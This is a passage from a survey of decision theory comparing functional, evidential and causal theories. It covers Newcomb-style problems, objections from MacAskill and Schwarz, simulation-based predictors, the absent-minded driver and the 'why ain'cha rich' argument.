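Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the node and its descendants *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators computing 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the world both depend on that sum, so anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too. The calculators needn't have a common history, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately. If a scribe in Paris writes down what one calculator shows, her notes depend on the sum too. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen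 to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

This distinction lets FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion case. An accurate predictor has to work out what the agent's procedure will output, so the forecast depends on that output:

output → act → payoff

output → forecast → box → payoff

Setting the output therefore changes both the forecast and the act, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. A lesion, by contrast, doesn't predict anyone's decision. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, it makes the agent like smoking, but she can't tell whether she likes it. The graph contains two versions of her procedure, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which version controls her act. If p is the probability of the lesion, setting the output of the version that likes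 smoking to "smoke" leaves p unchanged and gives her an expected gain of p × $1,000, so she should smoke.

Yudkowsky had used a similar example, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die of an abscess, compared with 8 and 11 percent among people without it. The gene isn't a descendant of the output, so a follower of TDT chews gum.

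FDT also differs from EDT in the prisoner's dilemma when the other player isn't a copy. Suppose two strangers make the same choice 90 percent of the time because they grew up in the same town, but they reason quite differently. Under EDT, cooperating has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting has an expected value of 1.2. Under FDT, the agent defects, as she would under CDT, because the other player's choice isn't a descendant of the agent's output.

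In retro blackmail, the researcher's forecast is a descendant of the node for the original code's output, so a program that followed FDT from the start would refuse to pay.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Under CDT, an agent should vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that the other nine all will. If she treats their choices as independent, each needs to be only about 46 percent likely to vote. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exaggerate the difficulty when they say that followers of CDT won't vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. But ten causal theorists who expect each other to stay at home will all do so. Ten agents who know that they share a procedure can avoid this by setting its output to "vote".

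### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. Evidential theories condition on the act, causal theories intervene in a physical graph, and functional theories intervene in a logical graph. Each theory is also either *updateful*, meaning that the agent chooses an act given what it has observed, or updateless. Wei Dai proposed the updateless approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

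| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the act and the observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | sets the act in a physical graph, given the observations | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | sets the act in a logical graph, given the observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
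| Updateless EDT | conditions on the policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | sets the policy in a physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | sets the policy in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, "one box" means taking one box when the agent sees the million. The table treats FDT as choosing a whole policy, while the formula above sets only the output for the current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the whole-policy version, but say the two versions differ only in some problems with several agents.

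In Transparent Newcomb, the agent one-boxes because it is updateless, and physical and logical graphs give the same answer. When the agent plays against a copy, it has nothing to observe, so being updateless makes no difference, and the recommended action depends on whether the graph is physical or logical.

MacDermott and colleagues had not seen updateful FDT described before. They get its graph by reversing the arrow between policy and act, so that choosing an act logically determines the policy and therefore the copy's policy too. They expect updateful FDT to disagree with EDT about evidential blackmail. But in this graph the researcher's message is a descendant of the act, as the baby's weight is in the birthweight problem, so the agent will refuse to pay only if she updates on the message before she intervenes.

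### Learning a logical graph

An experimenter can assign policies to people at random but cannot assign a different output to a program everywhere it runs, because a program with a different output is a different program. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, and wrote in 2023 that the theory's followers could not yet find out what they needed to know, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

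Exact copies are the easy case. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admits he has no complete method for computations that are only partly correlated, or for ones that reason about another computation without simulating it. He replies that causal theorists took their counterfactuals as given, and that the descriptions of puzzles such as Newcomb's include the structure. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

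These replies are good enough for programs that run the same code, where the arrows are as clear as most causal arrows. They don't help much with two people who have read the same books on decision theory. Whether one of them should cooperate depends on how strongly their choices are linked, and nobody knows how to measure the strength of that link.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead, which needs only correlations and makes the same recommendations as FDT throughout the table. They think the two diverge only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But they also diverge when a predictor uses ordinary statistics, as Neal's does. In that case updateless EDT recommends taking one box, while FDT recommends taking both because the category doesn't depend on the output of anyone's reasoning.

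### Supposing something mathematically false

If a procedure outputs "cooperate" for certain inputs, it does so as a matter of logic. An agent who asks what would happen if the procedure output "defect" for those inputs is supposing something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Schwarz raises three worries about this.

When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept every conclusion that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By this standard, if FDT takes one box, then "if FDT took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" would be true, but so would "if FDT took both boxes, the opaque box would be full".

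Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because the agent would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that it rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's proof about expected utility covers FDT, but the proof assumes coherent probabilities.

Finally, the supposition is about a procedure in general, and it is unclear whether FDT's answers in other problems would also change if it gave a different answer in one. If they would, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

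The philosopher William MacAskill describes this difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). When he imagines the closest world in which a truth of arithmetic is false, he imagines one with no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics.

The best answer to the worry about contradictions is that graph surgery recomputes only the node's descendants instead of drawing every conclusion from the supposition. The laws of nature and the rest of arithmetic aren't descendants of the agent's output, so they stay as they are. This works if the agent already has the right graph, so it depends entirely on finding one, which is an unsolved problem.

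Defenders can also say that coherence is too much to ask of anyone with limited time. A person who doesn't know what 123 × 456 is already gives some probability to false statements of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. In a discussion of Drescher's forum post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky points out that mathematicians believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and that they didn't regard this implication as trivial, as "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" is. These examples show that people can reason sensibly from such suppositions, but they don't give rules for doing so. They also help less once an agent has worked out what her procedure will do.

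Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that she imagine using a different decision procedure. They reply that the predictor modelled the procedure she actually has. For the forecast to match her imagined choice, she would have to imagine that predictors of her actual procedure expected a different choice, so she would again be supposing something impossible.

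### Drescher's digit of pi

In his post, Drescher describes a problem that arises even if the agent can reason well about mathematics. He first asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that supposing an output for one must let us infer something new about the other's output.

In Drescher's example, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large one if exactly one of the following is true:

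- the agent would take only that box on seeing it full;
- a certain distant digit of pi is zero.

She can't compute the digit, so she gives zero a probability of 10 percent. She then sees the million. She can infer that the digit isn't zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her decision. If she also stood to win a large bet on the digit being zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to win it, even though she has no influence over pi.

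In graph form, the mistake is a familiar one:

output → forecast → box ← digit

The box is a collider, and seeing it full links her output to the digit, just as the oracle's news links smoking to the genetic condition in the birthweight problem. In Yudkowsky's proposed repair, she treats what she learned from the box as evidence about a physical descendant of her output. When she supposes a different output, she recomputes the box and leaves the digit unchanged. With the digit at 10 percent, one-boxing gives a 90 percent chance of a full box and two-boxing a 10 percent chance. If she would take both boxes when she finds the large one empty, one-boxing is worth $900,100 and two-boxing $101,000, before adding the bet, which is worth the same in either case.

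This gives the right answer, but Yudkowsky conceded that it was a special rule and could only hope that something more elegant lay behind it. Drescher noted that the arrows can't be used to explain dependence, because the definition of dependence was supposed to determine where to draw them. The repair therefore works for an agent who already knows that the digit belongs upstream of the box.

### When two systems run the same computation

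MacAskill doubts there is any fact about which arrows to draw. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign sign marks positive numbers, but different things if it marks negative ones. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and whether they compute the same thing depends on how we read the displays. Whether a predictor has run the agent's own procedure would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

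The choice of reading doesn't matter much in this example, because either way the sum has an arrow to both displays, and anyone who knows how the machines work can say what each will show for any value of the sum. Similarly, the agent needs to know what a copy or a predictor will physically do for each of her possible outputs, whatever we call the computation.

MacAskill has a harder example, though. On most accounts of computation, one physical process can count as running very many computations at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure under a suitable interpretation, setting her output would also change the economy. Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that such problems affect other decision theories too and that FDT is at least an attempt to address them. Anyone who thinks that minds are computations also needs to explain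 which physical systems run which computations. But a solution is more urgent for FDT than for CDT, because FDT's advice about copies depends on one.

### Predictors that don't model the agent

MacAskill also argues that FDT takes both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the usual argument for taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Or it might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect her to find it hard to leave behind. Neither predictor runs or represents her decision procedure, so FDT should treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation.

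Demski suggested that FDT's defenders accept this and take both boxes against such predictors. That seems the right reply. It fits FDT's advice about the lesion, and people who agree with Neal will think it distinguishes sensibly between predictors. But defenders then can't argue for FDT just by pointing out that one-boxers usually end up rich, because one-boxers who face the predictor of Scots usually do too.

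Drawing a line between predicting an agent's choice and merely correlating with it creates a further difficulty. If a gene both inclines people towards one-boxing and, by some blind process, puts money in their boxes, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If someone instead looks at the gene, works out what the person will do and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking only one. MacAskill points to the cases in between, where whoever fills the box only half understands what they are doing. Somewhere among these cases, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

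Any theory that compares expected values switches recommendations at some points, which is harmless if the options are about equally good there. FDT can meet that condition if the agent is unsure whether the predictor models her. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing is $979,000 better if the forecast depends on her output, and two-boxing is $1,000 better if it doesn't. The options are equally good when she gives dependence a probability of about 0.1 percent, and above that she should take one box. This reply assumes that there is a fact for her to be unsure about, which MacAskill denies.

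### Bomb and Procreation

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her reputation doesn't matter.

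CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if her procedure output "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the best result.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski argues that Left is the best policy given the probabilities that define the problem. A policy of taking Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing her, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs her $100. Left is better by that standard unless her death is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the ways things could have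 gone.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out what the agent has since learned, as it does when the agent sees the full box in Transparent Newcomb. The stakes make this much harder to accept in Bomb. However, Bomb doesn't count against logical nodes, because updateful FDT uses them and takes Right, while updateless EDT takes Left without them.

Schwarz describes a case that does need both features of FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. Updateless CDT doesn't, because his policy has no physical effect on his father's choice. Updateful FDT doesn't either, because it takes into account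 his knowledge that he exists.

Readers of Schwarz's post objected that the father's choice can't have been quite the same as the son's, because the son's existence depended on the father's choice and the father's own existence did not. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe the two choices were the same. Another reader pointed out that followers of CDT and FDT face different payoffs here, because only the FDT follower would have to give up existing to stay childless. This is a fair reply to Schwarz's claim that FDT makes people in this position worse off, but it doesn't make FDT's advice easier to accept, since a man who already exists can't prevent his own birth by staying childless.

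## Predictors that simulate the agent

A causal theorist can take one box without adding a logical node to the causal graph if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. Suppose the simulation has the same thoughts as the original, and neither can tell which of the two it is. The agent then has to consider that she might be the simulation. If she is, her choice causally determines the forecast.

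Neal made this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). As Neal points out, Lewis had already described a predictor that makes a replica of Lewis and watches what the replica takes, but Lewis apparently didn't ask whether he might be the replica.

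### Two act nodes

The graph needs a separate node for each act:

policy → simulated act → forecast → box → payoff

policy → real act → payoff

The payoff is the money the real participant takes home. The forecast is a descendant of the simulated act but not of the real one. Surgery on either act leaves the policy and the other act unchanged, so there are four situations to consider. For now, suppose that the agent wants the real participant to have the money, whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

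| | She is real; simulation takes one | She is real; simulation takes both | She is simulated; real person takes one | She is simulated; real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates the other any more. If c is her probability of being the simulation, the expected causal gain from one-boxing is

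c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the gain is $499,500. The gain is positive whenever c is above 1/1001, or about 0.1 percent, so under CDT she should one-box even if she only slightly suspects that she is the simulation. The threshold is this low because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only ten times as much, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9 percent.

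EDT also recommends taking one box, but values it more highly than CDT does. Neal calculates the advantage of one-boxing under EDT as $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, which is nearly twice the CDT figure if the accuracy is close to 100 percent. The figures differ because the agent faces the choice twice, once as each instance, and CDT counts only the effects of each choice, while EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other instance.

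### Why an accurate predictor might have to simulate

Neal's statistical predictors are right about 70 to 77 percent of the time, and Neal doubts that better statistics could raise this to, say, 99.99 percent. A predictor that accurate would need detailed information about the individual's brain, which would vary so much between people that data on earlier people would be little help. Someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind while she deliberates, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To account for this, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and the room she is in, in detail.

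Aaronson argues for the same conclusion by noting that a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd or even number of letters. A predictor that could predict her choice whatever she based it on would need so much information about her that its model would amount to another copy of her.

The argument is weaker for people who have already made up their minds. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict without a simulation. But, like the philosophy student who faced the oracle, she can work out the forecast in advance, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Neal's claim is most plausible for people who are still undecided, and the two theories recommend different choices only for them.

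Nobody knows whether such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and whether a rougher copy would think enough like the person is an open empirical question. Neal suspects that a rougher copy would be a conscious being much like the original, but that copies of some people would quite often choose differently from them. An agent that was a program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal treats that as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would make two conscious beings or one.

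### The absent-minded driver

The calculation above changes one act and holds the other fixed, although the agent expects both instances to make the same choice. An older problem, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), illustrates this without a predictor.

A man is planning his drive home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

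Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, draw this as a single decision rule with arrows to both choices:

rule → choice at first exit → payoff

rule → choice at second exit → payoff

Each arrow out of the rule stands for a separate random draw, so if his rule is to continue with probability 2/3, he might continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

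At the bar he chooses the rule. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Always continuing would give him only 1.

Suppose he arrives at an exit, expecting to follow this plan. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so he should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. He considers changing what he does here, assuming he would still continue two times in three at the other exit.

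| | At the first exit (3/5) | At the second exit (2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the highway | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 2 because he would then get home one time in three and end up at the motel the other two. The averages are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any p, the difference between the two averages is (4 − 6p) / (1 + p). The numerator, 4 − 6p, is the rate at which the payoff he calculated at the bar changes with p, so the difference and the rate are zero at the same value of p.

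Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a driver who assumes that whatever he decides now, he will do again at the next exit. If he starts from the plan, with probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, he wants to continue only one time in three. If he then revises the probabilities to fit his new behaviour and recalculates, the only answer he can stick to is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 judged from the bar. Their paradox was that he wants a worse plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected since he left.

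A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explained that this calculation double-counts the payoff of a trip that passes both exits. If the driver holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, he still counts both visits, but credits each with only the difference his choice there makes.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's considerations at the bar and at the exits differ but are consistent. They argued that at either exit he can determine only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. In *The Forgetful Passenger* they restate the result that the best plan is still optimal when he comes to act.

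Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accepted these assumptions as plausible but not as the only reasonable ones. They asked why a driver who changes his mind now should treat this as no evidence about what he will do in exactly the same circumstances later. A causal theorist can reply that the driver will have forgotten this exit by the time he reaches the next, so his choice here can be evidence about his choice there without influencing it.

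The result also depends on how he weights the exits. He might instead give each possible trip its ordinary probability and divide that evenly among the exits it includes. If he planned to continue two times in three, he would then assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would want to continue more often than he had planned. He would settle on continuing about 74 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than the best plan.

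Piccione and Rubinstein argue against this second way of weighting. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone faces a situation once or twice, and she can't tell the occasions apart. By the second method, she is always 50 percent sure that she is in the one-visit case. Each time, she would accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she is and costs $1 if she isn't. Half the time she gains $1.10, and half the time she bets twice and loses $2, so she loses money on average. This is a good reason to count every visit when choosing how to act, though it may not settle what she should believe.

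If the driver cannot randomise, neither act is ratifiable when he holds his choice at the other exit fixed, as in Death in Damascus. If he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects always to leave, he must be at the first exit, where continuing is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. Yet when he plans at the bar, continuing is clearly the better of the two.

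### Predictors that simulate imperfectly

The same question about weights comes up when the predictor doesn't always run a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, so overall it is right 75 percent of the time.

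Under CDT, the agent takes one box with either of two ways of assigning probabilities to the instances. If she weights the instances by how often they occur, her probability of being the simulation is 1/3, and one-boxing gains about $332,667. If she splits the probability of each toss outcome evenly among the instances it produces, her probability of being the simulation is 1/4, and one-boxing gains $249,250.

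The methods disagree only about very poor predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates her with probability s and otherwise guesses, so that it is right with probability (1 + s)/2. With the first method, CDT recommends one box when s is above 0.001, which is an accuracy above 50.05 percent, the same threshold as for EDT. With the second method, CDT does so only when the accuracy is above about 50.1 percent.

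Another kind of imperfect predictor runs several simulations of the participant and predicts the choice that most of them make. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations, with participants who can choose at random. Suppose the real participant and each simulation take one box with probability p. A majority of the simulations then take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). The best value of p is about 0.99983. It is slightly below 1 because the real participant gets an extra $1,000 when she takes both boxes, while a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction.

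The improvement over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it would be larger with different amounts. If the opaque box held $2,000, the best plan would be to take one box about 91 percent of the time, for an average of $2,044 instead of $2,000.

Neal shows that a participant reaches the same answer while she is deliberating. She is real with probability 1/4, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She is one of the simulations with probability 3/4, but then her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from one-boxing is

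(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at the best value of p. If she thought the other instances were slightly more likely than this value to take one box, she would prefer to take both, and if she thought they were slightly less likely, she would prefer to take one.

But the gain is negative when p is zero. If she is sure that every other instance will take both boxes, her vote can't change the majority, so under CDT she takes both too. Two-boxing is therefore also ratifiable, and it pays only $1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the forecast depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy, the policy she would want to commit to beforehand is ratifiable, given suitable weights. They don't prove that a causal theorist would arrive at that policy. Wei Dai made a similar complaint about Aumann and colleagues' approach, under which several choices can be acceptable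 when only one is the best plan.

### One logical node or two acts

A functional decision theorist would replace the policy in the two-act graph with a logical node and intervene on that node. Setting its output to one-boxing changes both acts, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and her probability of being the simulation doesn't affect the comparison. A causal theorist who is unsure which instance she is can influence either the forecast or what the real participant takes, but not both.

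Neal thinks the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make the same choice. The benefit does show that differences between their acts can be useful. But the logical node could represent the probability of taking one box rather than the act itself. Setting that probability to 0.99983 for every instance of the agent gives the best result, and she never gets stuck at two-boxing because she doesn't hold the other instances fixed.

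The two treatments lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the copies are player 1 and player 2, and the agent has no idea which one she is.

| What she cares about | Gain from cooperating if she is player 1 | Gain if she is player 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
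| Her own payoff, whichever player she is | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1's payoff, whichever player she is | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Both payoffs equally | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If she is selfish, being unsure which player she is gives her no reason to cooperate, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 in either case. A functional decision theorist cooperates even if she is selfish. Newcomb's problem resembles the second row, in which both instances want money for the same person. A simulated participant who one-boxes gains nothing for herself.

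Cooper and colleagues extend the simulation approach to cases like this by supposing that the other player contains simulations of the agent that care about the agent's payoff. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora has to decide twice because a drug makes her forget the first occasion. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's decisions as if three simulations of Dorothea voted on it and Theodora followed the majority five times in six. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she should be 6/7 sure that she is a simulation. Three policies are ratifiable: cooperating about 88 percent of the time, which is the best policy available; cooperating about 36 percent of the time, which is the worst; and never cooperating.

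Mathematically, this shows how much a causal theorist could achieve by adjusting her beliefs about which instance she is, but it gives a selfish player no reason to hold those beliefs. A twin deciding for her own benefit doesn't normally contain simulations working for her sister. The approach also needs the agent to be unsure who she is, and she might not be. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in differently coloured shoes. Each can tell which twin she is, but their choices may be just as closely linked as before.

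### What the simulation is and what it wants

Neal's argument assumes that consciousness depends only on how a system functions, and therefore that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. If such a simulation would not be conscious, a participant who knows she is conscious also knows she is not a simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that uses statistical categories, and take both boxes.

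She would have to be very sure of this, though. If she gives even a 5 percent chance that such a simulation is conscious, her probability of being the simulation is at least 2.5 percent by either method of weighting, far above the 0.1 percent that CDT requires.

A predictor might also be accurate without simulating any deliberation, for example by proving from a program's code what the program will do. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then an agent should perhaps think she might be the prediction, because it matches her behaviour as reliably as a copy would. This is hard to accept, because a proof involves no deliberation, so an agent who is deliberating can tell that she isn't part of one. Functional decision theory avoids this difficulty, since the prediction still depends on the output of her decision procedure.

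CDT's recommendation also depends on whose money the simulation cares about. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, whatever it chooses. If the simulation cares only about its own future, its choice makes no difference to anything it values, so the agent should decide as if she were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again, and EDT recommends taking one.

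Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. The simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real participant and can never be sure that it is not her. People also change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me, now" would have no reason to care about her own future. This last point is the weakest, because a person normally becomes her future self, but the simulation will never become the real participant. But if the agent is equally likely to be either, the simulation only needs to value the real participant's money more than a thousandth as much as she does for one-boxing to be better under CDT.

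Neal's reasons why a simulation would care about the original apply equally to exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma, who also have the same thoughts and may not know which of them is which. If those reasons are sufficient, the copies should care about each other too, and under CDT they should then cooperate. A causal theorist therefore can't easily rely on this concern in Newcomb's problem while assuming that copies in the prisoner's dilemma are completely selfish.

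### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In the standard problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but she doesn't know this if she might be the simulation. The first premise of the argument for taking both boxes is that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. This is true if she is the real participant but false if she is the simulation.

Neal accepts that this may break the terms of the problem. If it does, Neal concludes that no genuine Newcomb problem can have a nearly perfect predictor. If it doesn't, EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box against such a predictor. Either way, the strong intuition that one-boxing is right when the predictor is almost never wrong does not support EDT over CDT. This conclusion depends on the claim that only a simulation could be so accurate.

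An evidential theorist might try to restore the original problem by giving the real participant some sign that she is real, such as a green light that is missing from the simulated room. If both instances knew what the light meant, a causal theorist in the simulated room would take one box to help the real participant, who would then take both and leave with $1,001,000, making the forecast wrong. To predict a causal theorist accurately, the predictor has to show the simulation a green light too, so the participant cannot use the light to tell whether she is real.

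A better version of the problem would stipulate that the simulation has no experiences and that the participant knows this. She can then be certain that the predictor filled the boxes before she began to deliberate, so causal and evidential decision theory disagree again.

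## Comparing the theories by how well their followers do

When the participant knows that she isn't a simulation, one-boxers still usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Many evidential theorists think this shows that one-boxers choose better. Lewis named the argument after their taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, takes this version from Ahmed and Price:

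1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box make more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Causal theorists accept the first premise, which follows from the description of the problem, but they can object that step 3 is ambiguous. Although one-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers, it doesn't follow that any two-boxer would have ended up richer by taking one box.

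### Different opportunities

Gibbard and Harper drew a different conclusion. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that a two-boxer never had the chance to choose a million, because the box that could have held it was already empty when she chose. Joyce also holds that the predictor rewards irrationality.

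Lewis nevertheless thought the dispute was a standoff. He tried to imagine a predictor who treats evidential theorists the same way, by filling the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard, but such a predictor is impossible. If an agent believes a choice is a sign that the box contains the million, EDT recommends that choice because it is good news. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that their theory could leave them poor in this way.

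In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends the causal theorists' reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month gets rich, while a green-eyed player who takes both doesn't. The blue-eyed player owes her wealth to her eyes, and would have been richer still if she had taken both boxes. Wells applies the same reasoning to a predictor who scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

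The example shows that the richer player isn't necessarily the better chooser. But the players know their own eye colour, so EDT also tells each of them to take both boxes. An evidential theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is different because the agent doesn't know what the scan found.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* makes the idea of equal opportunities precise, using a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. A one-boxer and a two-boxer each face the problem many times, and we can calculate what each act would earn on average in each player's series of games.

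| | Box is full | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-boxer's games | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| The two-boxer's games | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The argument from riches compares $900,000 with $101,000. A causal theorist compares the two acts within each row, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more.

Equalising opportunities in this way creates a problem in another of Gallow's games. A player picks a black door or a white one, and a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time has left $100 behind the door it expected her not to pick. Someone who always picks black makes $20 on average, but would have made $80 in the same games by picking white. Someone who always picks white also makes $20 on average and would have made $80 by picking black, so both choices are wrong by this comparison.

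### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. In their words, the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They agree that a problem can be rigged, for example by a mind reader who pays only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. That would be no reason to choose alphabetically, because the money would depend on how people decide. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

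Some proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT follower. That follower always loses, while followers of other theories might win. The game seems unfair to her, even though the outcome depends only on what players do.

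Their answer rebuts the charge that the predictor singles out causal theorists, but it doesn't answer the complaint about opportunities, because the predictor fills the box based on a forecast of the act, not the act itself. If the forecast relies on birthplace, people from the right place get the million whatever they do. The predictor responds to the agent's act only if it would have forecast differently if she had been going to act differently, which depends on how it makes its forecasts.

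### Games that evidential theorists lose

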